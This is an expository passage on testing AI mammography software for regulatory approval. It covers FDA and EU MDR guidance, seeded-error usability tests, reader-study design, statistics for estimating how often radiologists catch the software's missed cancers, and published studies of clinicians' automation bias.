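FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) gives detailed advice on final user tests. FDA first issued this guidance in 2016 and revised it in August 2026. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the revision did not fundamentally change the expectations for these tests. The guidance has no legal force in Europe, but much of it is useful to any manufacturer planning a test.

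In the 2016 text, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The mammography software has one group, radiologists who read at least 3,000 screening mammograms a year. If the manufacturer also wanted to sell to generalists, it would need at least 15 of them too. It should recruit some radiologists who read just over 3,000 a year, because a panel of leading specialists would probably do better than the manufacturer's customers. The manufacturer's own employees should not take part.

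Participants should receive the same training as customers, then have a break before the test, because people forget what they have learned. The FDA considers an hour's break enough in some cases and a day or more appropriate in others. For an oversight claim, even a day seems short. A radiologist who heard yesterday that the software misses cancers will probably search harder than one who heard it three months ago. The first radiologist has also had no time to get used to the software being right. The manufacturer could let participants read archived mammograms with the software for several weeks before the test, so that their habits are closer to those of regular users.

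In the test, each radiologist reads 120 examinations alone, in two two-hour sessions with a break between them. This is the fastest pace the oversight claim allows. She works in a darkened room with the previous mammograms on screen, and the telephone rings now and then. The instructions for use are within reach, but nobody tells her to read them. She does not think aloud. The FDA rules out thinking aloud in final tests because people don't work that way in practice, and describing her search might also make her search more thoroughly.

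The 120 examinations could have this composition:

| Examination | Number | The radiologist succeeds if she |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer, no outline | 99 | reports it as normal |
| No cancer, false outline | 11 | dismisses the outline and does not recall the woman |
| Cancer, correct outline | 9 | recalls the woman because of the cancer |
| Visible cancer, no outline | 1 | finds the cancer and recalls the woman |

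The 11 false outlines and the one missed cancer are seeded errors, which the manufacturer put in the test on purpose. The other 108 outputs are correct. The set includes both false outlines and a missed cancer because how well users notice one kind of error does not show how well they notice the other.

The manufacturer must not hint that the test is about errors. It can truthfully tell participants that it is studying how radiologists read with the software, and that the set contains more cancers than a normal day's work. Any warning about the software's limits should be the one customers receive, in the same words and at the same point. After the last interview, the manufacturer should explain to participants what it held back and why, and let them withdraw their results.

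### How many errors to plant

In the earlier example, 60 of 100,000 women had a visible cancer that the software left unmarked, or about one in 1,670. At 30 examinations an hour, a radiologist would read for about 56 hours on average before seeing one. No manufacturer can run a usability test that long, so the test has to include these errors more often than they occur in practice. Even one in 120 is about 14 times the real rate. False outlines don't have to be made more frequent, because the example assumes that the software draws them on the images of one in ten healthy women.

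Once a radiologist has found two cancers that the software did not mark, she knows that it is unreliable and may start to read as if it were switched off. Planting five such cancers would give five results from each radiologist, but after the second find, the test would measure how well she searches after a warning, which is not what the manufacturer claims.

Adding correctly outlined cancers would make the software look reliable again, but the set would then contain far more cancers than radiologists normally see. To keep the software's miss rate at 10%, five unmarked cancers would need 45 outlined ones beside them, so 50 of the 120 women would have cancer. Even the set in the table has cancer in one examination in 12, compared with one in 167 in the screening example. Radiologists will notice this and will probably search harder than usual. The manufacturer should therefore take it very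 seriously if they still overlook the unmarked cancer, but even if they find it, they might have missed it in routine screening.

Once a radiologist notices that the device has left a cancer unmarked, she may read more carefully, so her response to the first unmarked cancer is the most informative. A manufacturer that plants several should report the first separately. The first should appear in the second session, after a long run of mostly correct outputs, and at a different point for each radiologist in case they talk to one another. The manufacturer could also use five different cancers, each shown to three radiologists, so that the result does not depend on a single image.

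It is uncertain how quickly users become suspicious. In the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants reported unprompted that the AI's performance had declined. Mammography might be different, because a radiologist who has found a cancer can see that the AI has not outlined it.

Several research experiments have planted wrong outputs in a similar way. Dratsch and colleagues, using mammograms, and Kim and colleagues, using brain scans, showed readers a run of correct outputs before the wrong ones, and a manufacturer could do the same. The researchers needed many wrong outputs to compare groups of readers, so their error rates are too high for a test meant to resemble a working clinic. Both studies were also behavioural experiments rather than final tests of a finished product under IEC 62366-1. Reports of those final tests go into confidential technical files.

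### Recording actions and finding causes

The manufacturer should define success for each task before the test, as in the table. It should also ask radiologists to mark the finding that led to each recall. Otherwise, a radiologist who misses a cancer but recalls the woman because of a harmless cyst would be counted as having detected the cancer.

The software can log whether the radiologist enlarged the area with the cancer, opened the previous mammograms or changed her decision. Reading times may help to explain a failure, though the FDA does not accept speed as a measure of success unless it matters clinically. The FDA also expects manufacturers to record close calls, in which a user makes an error but corrects it in time. A radiologist who saves an examination as normal, then reopens it and recalls the woman, has had a close call, and another radiologist might make the same error without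 correcting it.

The interview comes after all the reading. It should begin with open, neutral questions about the software in general, then move to each error with a question like "What happened here?" Questions about the software's limits should come last, because asking them earlier would reveal what the test is about.

A single overlooked cancer can have several explanations, and they call for different remedies:

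- The radiologist never looked at that part of the breast because the outlines were elsewhere. Hiding the outlines at first may help.
- She looked at the cancer but did not recognise it. The interface may have played no part, and the manufacturer should check whether radiologists find this cancer without the software.
- She noticed something but dismissed it because the software had not outlined it. Better information about what the software misses might help, if a further test confirms that it does.
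- She wanted to recall the woman but pressed the wrong button. The manufacturer has to change the layout.

Participants can't always say which of these happened. The FDA notes that some users do not realise they have made an error and others give unhelpful explanations. A radiologist who has just seen the cancer she overlooked may also invent a plausible reason for missing it. The logs provide a check on her account. If she says she examined the area closely but the logs show she never enlarged it, the manufacturer should not rely on her explanation alone.

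Suppose six of the 15 radiologists overlook the unmarked cancer. Four say they closed the examination when a counter on the screen turned green to show that they had reviewed every outline, and their accounts match the logs. The counter is a design fault because it leads users to think they have finished when they have only checked the software's suggestions. The manufacturer should remove it and test the new version on other radiologists, since the first 15 now know what to look for.

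It would be easier for the manufacturer to dismiss the failures as a product of the test. The FDA allows a manufacturer to class an error as a "test artifact" if interviews show that unrealistic test conditions caused it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user does not check a component's expiry date because he did not expect the test to include expired components, and the sample analysis calls for no redesign.

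That reasoning could excuse almost any failure to oversee AI. A radiologist who missed a wrong output might well say she had not expected the manufacturer to show her one. But the test is supposed to detect whether users fail to expect errors, and she may expect them even less after a year of good results. The manufacturer should therefore accept this explanation only if something specific to the test misled her, such as a moderator saying the software had been checked that morning. The FDA warns that if one report contains many such explanations, the manufacturer may have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

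Some users know the rule and break it anyway. In another of the FDA's examples, people testing a blood glucose meter read the warning about infection but did not disinfect their finger, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk, since changing the interface further would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. A manufacturer of detection software could make the same argument about radiologists who skip the full search, but only after trying designs that make skipping it harder.

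### Why trust questionnaires do not measure checking

Asking radiologists how much they trust the software would be a cheaper way to test for blind trust, but their answers would not show whether anyone searched the unmarked parts of an image. A manufacturer might still report an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and call it "appropriate trust".

How much radiologists trust the software does not always match how carefully they check it. One who trusts it completely may still search every image from habit, while one who distrusts it may have no time to check. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two radiologists felt legally bound to follow up doubtful marks. They would have appeared suitably sceptical in a questionnaire, but their patients would still have had unnecessary scans.

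People are also unreliable at reporting their own lapses. Few radiologists would say on a questionnaire that they accept results without looking, and those who overlook a cancer don't know it. The FDA notes that a user can make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints, so it accepts interviews as a supplement to observation but not as a replacement.

A manufacturer that chooses between two designs by satisfaction scores could end up with the one in which users check the device less. Radiologists, for example, may dislike having to record an opinion before they see the outlines, because it takes longer. The scores are still worth collecting to find out whether users dislike a safety feature, since those who hate it will look for ways around it.

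### What 15 users can show

Suppose that the button for dismissing an outline is next to the one for enlarging the image, and that some radiologists press the wrong one during the test and lose a correct outline. If each has the same probability *p* of doing this, and they act independently, the probability that at least one of *n* radiologists does it is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Number of users | Error that 10% make | Error that 5% make | Error that 1% make | Highest true rate compatible with no failures |
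|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% | 45% |
| 15 | 79% | 54% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 26% | 10% |
| 60 | over 99% | 95% | 45% | 5% |

With 15 users, the manufacturer has about a 79% chance of seeing, at least once, an error that one in ten users would make, but only about a 54% chance if one in twenty would make it.

The last column covers tests in which no user makes the error. If the true error rate were 18%, a test with 15 users would still have a 5% chance of showing no errors, so 18% is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. Even when none of the 15 users makes the error, more than one radiologist in six might make it in routine use.

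The FDA's minimum of 15 draws on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same piece of software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and the worst sample found 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average but only 55% in the worst case. These figures look better than those in the table because they cover all the problems in that software, presumably including many that most people ran into. They are a poor guide to whether a sample would reveal a rare error that could kill someone. The FDA acknowledges that people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem, and that no formula gives a statistically correct sample size.

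Regulators that follow IEC 62366-1 generally do not prescribe how many users to test. A European manufacturer therefore has to justify its own number, and citing the FDA's recommendation of 15 is at best a partial justification. The manufacturer should also state how common an error would have to be for the test to have a good chance of revealing it.

Overlooked cancers are different because they are unlikely to be rare. If radiologists overlook 40% of unmarked cancers, a test with 15 unmarked cancers will almost certainly include at least one failure, and probably about six. That is enough to investigate causes and find a fault like the green counter.

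A test with 15 radiologists is too small to establish a catch rate. If nine of them find the cancer the device failed to mark, the observed rate is 60%, which matches the manufacturer's claim. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 84%, so the result is consistent with a true rate of either 40% or 80%.

If all 15 radiologists found the cancer, the same bound as before would put the catch rate at 82% or higher, well above the claimed 60%. However, this calculation allows only for chance in the choice of radiologists. The test used just five cancers, and the manufacturer may have picked ones that are easier to see than those the software usually misses. The unusual number of cancers in the set may also have kept the radiologists alert. To get a figure it can use in the risk file, the manufacturer needs a reader study with many more cases and enough readers to show how much they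 differ.

The FDA takes much the same view of its own tests, which it calls "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". They are meant to find and improve the part of the interface that causes an error, not to measure how often the error occurs or compare that rate with a numerical limit. A manufacturer that tests 15 users and enters "catch rate 60%" in its risk file is therefore using the test for a measurement it wasn't designed to provide.

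### What the FDA expects for AI devices

The FDA says final tests should reveal no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could eliminate or reduce. Nearly every detection aid would fail if this standard were applied literally, because some radiologist will always overlook something. The manufacturer can still succeed if it analyses the errors well and shows that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A notified body has reason to ask for much the same under the MDR's rules on reducing and accepting risk.

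One difference is that the FDA normally wants participants who live in the United States, because clinical practice elsewhere may affect the results. A European manufacturer that plans to sell in both markets may therefore need some US-based radiologists. They may be more used to reading alone, as the oversight claim requires, than their European colleagues are.

The FDA deals more directly with checking in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It observes that users may be unable to verify a device's recommendations easily and independently, which can lead to errors of use and interpretation. It expects the problem to be worse when users have little training in interpreting such outputs, when they must act urgently and when updates change the model. If an error in some task could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should run a full validation test with users. Otherwise it may choose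 another method, but if it relies on information to control a risk, it should show that users can find that information and apply it in real clinical decisions.

For complex devices, the FDA suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they then did. This comes close to the notified bodies' question about blind trust. But the draft's usability appendix does not ask manufacturers to plant wrong outputs, and without them a small study might contain no missed cancers. The older guidance offers a better basis for planting them, because the FDA says there that tests should include rare situations where an error could cause serious harm.

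The FDA published the AI guidance in January 2025 as a draft that is not for implementation. The final version is on the lower-priority B-list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, an FDA work plan for the year to September 2026. The B-list also included guidance on which human factors documents to submit, which the FDA finalised in May 2026 and began to apply on 1 August.

Agency staff explained the new documentation rules at a July town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Submissions fall into three categories. If a change does not affect how people use the device, the manufacturer sends only a conclusion and a short summary. If the change does affect use but no new user test seems necessary, the manufacturer explains why. It submits a full report with a user test only in the highest category.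 The categories determine what the FDA sees but do not change the manufacturer's duty to consider human factors during design.

One of the staff's examples for the lowest category is an update that improves how well software detects lesions in the digestive tract and leaves the interface unchanged. That placement seems too lenient for a device that depends on human oversight. As the risk analysis showed, an update that makes the mammography software more accurate could lower the catch rate even if the interface stays the same. A notified body should ask for more than an unchanged interface before it accepts an old user test as evidence for a new algorithm.

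## Measuring clinicians' performance with the device

The manufacturer of the mammography software could learn from the user test with 15 radiologists why people overlook unmarked cancers, but the test only narrowed the catch rate to between about 32% and 84%. A more precise estimate has to come from clinical evaluation, in which a manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data to show that its device is safe and benefits patients when people use it as intended.

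### When a usability test is not enough

Article 61 of the MDR requires the manufacturer to specify and justify how much clinical evidence its device needs. The main guidance for software is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), usually cited as MDCG 2020-1. Like MDCG's other guidance, it is not legally binding.

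MDCG expects evidence on three points. The software's output must relate to the medical condition, which the literature can often show. The software must produce that output accurately and reliably, which the manufacturer can test on archived mammograms without a radiologist. Finally, users must be able to achieve clinically relevant results with the software, which MDCG calls clinical performance. To show this, manufacturers should test the software in its intended conditions of use and "with all intended user group(s)". An oversight claim falls under clinical performance because it describes what radiologists achieve with the software.

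Measuring clinicians' performance with the device does not always require a clinical study. In one of MDCG's examples, software that detects aneurysms, spinal fractures and liver cysts on CT scans, a usability assessment with the intended users is enough when combined with the literature and technical tests. A manufacturer of detection software could cite this example, but MDCG cautions that its examples do not confirm the route for any particular device. This example also includes no claim that radiologists make up for what the software misses.

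A manufacturer can find out how much its risk calculation depends on its oversight claim by setting the catch rate to zero. If the risk is still acceptable, a usability test may be all it needs. At a catch rate of zero, the mammography software would leave 60 cancers undetected per 100,000 examinations, above the manufacturer's limit of 24, so the manufacturer needs a measured rate.

MDCG says that a prospective study, which follows patients from the examination onwards, may be necessary if the output affects how doctors manage patients. It considers a retrospective analysis more suitable if the research cannot affect anyone's care and the manufacturer has enough good data from the target population. The software's outlines influence which women a radiologist recalls, so an assessor could reasonably ask for prospective data as well as a study on archived images. If the software were in class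 III, the MDR would require a clinical investigation unless an Article 61 exemption applied.

A manufacturer that wants to rely on non-clinical tests alone has to justify this from the results of its risk management. In their questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer has justified its decision whether to run a clinical investigation, and whether it has shown the expected benefit against acceptance criteria it defined beforehand.

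### Why the device's accuracy is not the team's accuracy

Manufacturers usually have far more data on their software alone than on people using it, but a clinician using good software can do worse than the software by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but they suggest that some may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

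The manufacturer has to measure the accuracy of final decisions as well as how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, because a high catch rate does not guarantee high final accuracy. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong opinion from the AI as after one from a colleague. But the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers did, which left more errors to correct. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as the first reader and 85.0% with a human.

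In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, an older generation of marking software, for breast screening. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the assumed benefit. Pesapane argues that evaluations should assess the "clinician-model pair".

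### Designing a reader study

In a reader study, many clinicians judge the same set of cases with and without the device. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a typical example from breast screening, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both unaided and with a commercial AI system. According to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*, the 12 readers were better on average at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women when they had the AI. This supports a claim of benefit, but it would be a weak basis for an oversight claim. Software that misses 10% of cancers would leave only seven or eight of the 75 unmarked, which gives few cases for testing whether readers catch its misses.

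The manufacturer of the mammography software therefore has to look for unmarked cancers. It expects 60 in 100,000 examinations, so it would have to run the software on about 50,000 archived mammograms to find 30. The archive should come from clinics whose images were not used in training. The manufacturer should also avoid selecting among the unmarked cancers, since it could easily raise the catch rate by picking the obvious ones.

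If the test set includes only cancers that the original radiologists found, readers will do better on it than they would in a clinic, because humans have already shown they can spot every cancer in it. The set also needs cancers that were found later, at the next screening or because of symptoms, if the expert panel can see them on the original image.

Each of 20 radiologists could read 600 examinations: 30 unmarked cancers, 90 correctly outlined cancers, 48 false outlines on healthy women, and 432 healthy women with no outline. At 30 examinations an hour, this takes ten two-hour sessions, with three unmarked cancers in each. Each radiologist then repeats the sessions in the other condition, so the study takes 800 hours of radiologists' time in total.

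Half of the readers should start with the software and half without it, then switch after at least several weeks so that they forget the images. If everybody reads unaided first, any improvement with the software may just be practice. Before the first session, the manufacturer should set the main outcome, the analysis and the result that would count as success.

In this set, the software misses 25% of the cancers, compared with 10% in practice. Readers may notice and trust it less. The manufacturer can check for this by comparing early and late sessions. If readers catch 30% of the unmarked cancers in the first two sessions and 50% in the last two, they have probably learned to distrust the software, and the 30% figure is likely closer to clinical practice.

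The legal status of such a study is not entirely clear. The MDR defines a clinical investigation as any systematic investigation involving human subjects that assesses a device's safety or performance. MDCG says retrospective studies before certification must meet the formal requirements "as far as appropriate", which leaves room for disagreement. The manufacturer should settle the question with the national authority before recruiting anyone.

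### Defining the effect of automation bias

Radiologists overlook some cancers with or without software, so the manufacturer cannot blame automation bias for every unmarked cancer they miss. The share due to automation bias is a difference:

**effect of automation bias = error rate when the device is wrong − unaided error rate on the same cases**

Suppose the radiologists in the study miss 60% of the unmarked cancers when they use the software and 40% of the same cancers when they read unaided, an effect of 20 percentage points. Of the 36 cancers missed per 100,000 examinations with the software, radiologists would have missed 24 without it, and the software accounts for the other 12.

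The manufacturer has to compare radiologists with and without the software on the same cases. In the example, unaided radiologists miss only 20% of all visible cancers, because many of those are easier to see than the ones the software misses. Subtracting that figure would give an effect of 40 points, twice the true effect.

The risk file still needs the catch rate, since the harm to a patient is the same whatever caused the miss. The effect of automation bias helps the manufacturer decide how to reduce misses. If the effect is large, hiding the outlines at first might help. If it is close to zero, the cancers are hard to see, and the manufacturer needs better software or a second reader. False outlines need a separate calculation.

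### Calculating the catch rate

Suppose the 20 readers each judge 30 unmarked cancers with the software and catch the cancer in 240 of the 600 readings, or 40%. These readings are not independent, because a careful radiologist tends to catch more of the 30 cancers than a careless one. Each further reading by the same person therefore adds less information than a reading by somebody new.

Statisticians express this as a within-reader correlation, which is zero if readers do not differ at all and one if each reader catches either everything or nothing. The number of independent readings that would carry the same information is:

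**effective readings = readings ÷ (1 + (cases per reader − 1) × within-reader correlation)**

With an assumed correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 600 readings provide about as much information as 245 independent readings. The 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* from *n* independent readings is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 34% to 46%. Radiologists would miss between 32 and 40 of the 60 unmarked cancers at rates in this range.

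Even this interval is too narrow, because the cancers vary as well as the readers. If the 30 cancers happen to be unusually faint, all 20 readers will do badly. To allow for this, the manufacturer also adds to the divisor the within-case correlation multiplied by one less than the number of readers per case. With a within-case correlation of 0.2, which is also assumed, the result is much less precise.

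| What the calculation allows for | Effective readings | Interval for the catch rate | Missed among 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 600 | 36% to 44% | 34 to 38 |
| Differences between readers | 245 | 34% to 46% | 32 to 40 |
| Differences between readers and between 30 cancers | 96 | 30% to 50% | 30 to 42 |
| The same, with 120 cancers and five readers for each | 185 | 33% to 47% | 32 to 40 |

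Recruiting more radiologists would hardly help, because with 40 readers and the same 30 cancers, the interval would still run from 31% to 49%. Spreading the same work over 120 different cancers is better, but the manufacturer would need an archive of about 200,000 mammograms to find them.

All four intervals lie below 60%, so the study refutes the manufacturer's claim whichever calculation is used. An observed rate of 60% would not be enough to support the claim, because the true rate could easily be lower. With 30 cancers and the assumed correlations, readers would have to catch about 70% for the lower end of the interval to reach 60%. A manufacturer should calculate this threshold before the study, using correlations from a pilot, because a good result could otherwise be too imprecise to support the claim.

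### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was for several years the standard reference on the subject. In its experiment, radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily drawn towards categories that were too high. Because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, it does not measure the effect of automation bias as defined above.

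*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what the manufacturer needs. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The set contained 40 cancers, 14 of which the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, an automation bias effect of about 32 percentage points.

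The same readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided. Perhaps a low suspicion score next to a mark reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* illustrates a case in which the AI gave its marks scores of 35% or less, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

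Both results could also be explained by readers becoming less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The eye-tracking data give some support to automation bias, since readers fixated less often on cancers the AI had missed, though the difference was small (0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how the readers looked at the images. The study is also small. With the correlations assumed above, 10 readers and 14 cancers would give an interval of roughly 24% to 54% around a catch rate of 39%.

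Other studies measured how often readers followed wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment led by Pesapane in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the readers. Readers followed the advice in 36% of the altered cases when they saw it before doing their own reading, and changed a correct answer to match it in 34% when they saw it afterwards. Both rates fell by about half when the researchers added heat maps, but every reader used the maps in the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed.

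The rate at which clinicians follow wrong AI advice can mislead, because they often make the same mistake without seeing the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by hiding the AI's suggestions in some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations where they could see its suggestions and in 40% where they could not.

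After statistical adjustment, the difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. The study therefore does not establish that the doctors relied on the assistant too much, though the 57% alone might well have suggested that they did. Overall, the assistant helped the doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

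The table shows the studies with enough data to calculate an effect. In the study by Kim and colleagues, radiologists read brain scans with false aneurysm marks, and any rating other than "certainly no aneurysm" counts as an error.

| Study | The device's error | Error rate with the device | Unaided error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | 61% | 29% | 32 points |
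| Taib and colleagues | False mark | 61% | 79% | −18 points |
| Kim and colleagues, least experienced | False mark | 77% | 37% | 40 points |
| Kim and colleagues, moderately experienced | False mark | 53% | 40% | 13 points |
| Kim and colleagues, most experienced | False mark | 37% | 37% | 0 points |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | 57% | 40% | 17 points |

Rainey and colleagues tested radiographers and students on X-rays, and wrong feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among the students. The effect evidently varies too much with the device, the kind of error and the users for any single figure to serve as a default in risk files.

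In two trials of language models, researchers planted errors in the models' output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, but for half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

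This finding is worrying for a manufacturer that relies on training, because even trained physicians followed bad advice they were free to ignore. No untrained physicians took part, so the trial does not show that training is useless. Nobody worked without AI either, a limitation the trial shares with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. All could see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines cases with correct and wrong advice, so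 a manufacturer could not use it to work out how often physicians catch wrong advice.

### Large screening studies

The best evidence that radiologists can work well with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists in that group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and did 44% less reading.

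The final results, from early 2026, cover interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. They matter for oversight because some of them are cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, includes 1 (no difference), although Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, describes the result as a significant decrease. The trial did show that the AI group did not have materially more interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

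PRAIM, a German study that Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, was larger but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. They chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of examinations may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not remove.

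Neither study reports a catch rate, which can fall even while total detection rises. To calculate one, researchers would have to review the interval cancers, decide which were visible on the earlier mammogram and check whether the AI had marked them. A manufacturer whose device resembled the one in MASAI could still make a different, perhaps better argument, that if the whole workflow misses no more cancers than double reading does, patients are no worse off, whatever the catch rate. That argument would not work for the mammography software, because its single reader has no colleague to look at the riskiest cases.

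### Skill after exposure to AI

Using AI may also change how well clinicians work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the main evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

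A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study was not randomised, and that seasonal variation, a general trend or a different mix of patients could explain the change. The study also covered only three months on either side of AI's introduction, in one country. Even if AI was responsible, the endoscopists may have lost motivation or changed their routine without losing any skill. By contrast, a randomised trial of 685 patients found that AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use.

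Loss of skill would complicate the measurement of automation bias. Suppose radiologists overlook 40% of the cancers the software doesn't mark when they read unaided, and 60% when they use it. If after two years the unaided figure has risen to 50% and the aided figure is still 60%, the effect of automation bias would appear to have halved, from 20 percentage points to 10, although radiologists using the software overlook just as many of these cancers. The manufacturer should therefore keep the original unaided figure as its baseline and avoid recruiting only long-standing AI users for its unaided readings.

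### From the laboratory to the clinic

Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' study had cancer, as did half of those in Pesapane's experiment. In screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so readers in the laboratory, like those in the user test, are probably more alert. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the Harvard vision researcher Dr Wolfe as saying that people miss more as disease becomes rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that marking software can reduce this tendency when it is accurate but leads people to miss more cancers when it is not.

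Other differences may make laboratory readers less careful. No patient will suffer if they get a case wrong, and they may have no experience of the software's weaknesses. Hall reports that the readers in the British study had little previous exposure to AI.

Radiologists seemed to trust the AI too little in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in a real Stockholm screening programme that used AI as an independent third reader for about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' view that this behaviour may reduce the benefit of AI in screening. In this workflow, humans always made the final decision on an AI flag, and readers who see the AI's marks from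 the start may behave differently. It is not safe to assume that a laboratory result errs in a known direction.

A manufacturer could measure the catch rate in working clinics by having a second radiologist read every mammogram without the outlines. This would also protect the women, since the second radiologist could recall anyone whose cancer the first had missed. But four clinics that each read 25,000 mammograms a year would need a year to come across 60 unmarked cancers. The researchers would then need to wait until the next screening to find out which cancers both radiologists had missed.

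Few manufacturers could do this before certification. A more realistic plan is to take the catch rate from a reader study and run a smaller prospective study of recalls, reading times and cancers found. The prospective study could at least show whether radiologists in a clinic read at the same pace as in the reader study and still open the previous mammograms. If they read twice as fast, the manufacturer has little reason to expect the same catch rate.

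### What a manufacturer can borrow from published studies

According to MDCG's summary of the MDR definition, clinical data must come from the use of the device itself or of another device that the manufacturer can show to be equivalent. The AI in the 2023 mammography experiment was not a real product, so the experiment's results are not clinical data about any device. They can still go into the file as background on the risk.

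Equivalence is hard to establish for an oversight claim. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2020-5* (2020) requires the two devices to have the same intended purpose, patient population and conditions of use. The manufacturer must also identify every difference between them and justify why none affects safety or clinical performance. It must choose a single device for comparison and may not combine the detection rate of one product with the catch rate of another.

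Two mammography products could have similar specifications and still affect radiologists differently. One might outline areas on the mammograms of 10% of healthy women and the other 3%, or one might display a score. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a language model's step-by-step reasoning clearly improved radiologists' accuracy, but a ranked list from the same model improved it by a statistically insignificant 2.5 points. A manufacturer that wants to use a catch rate measured with another product would therefore have to show that the display, the alarm threshold and the kinds of cancer that the software misses are much the same, which may take most of the work of a new study.

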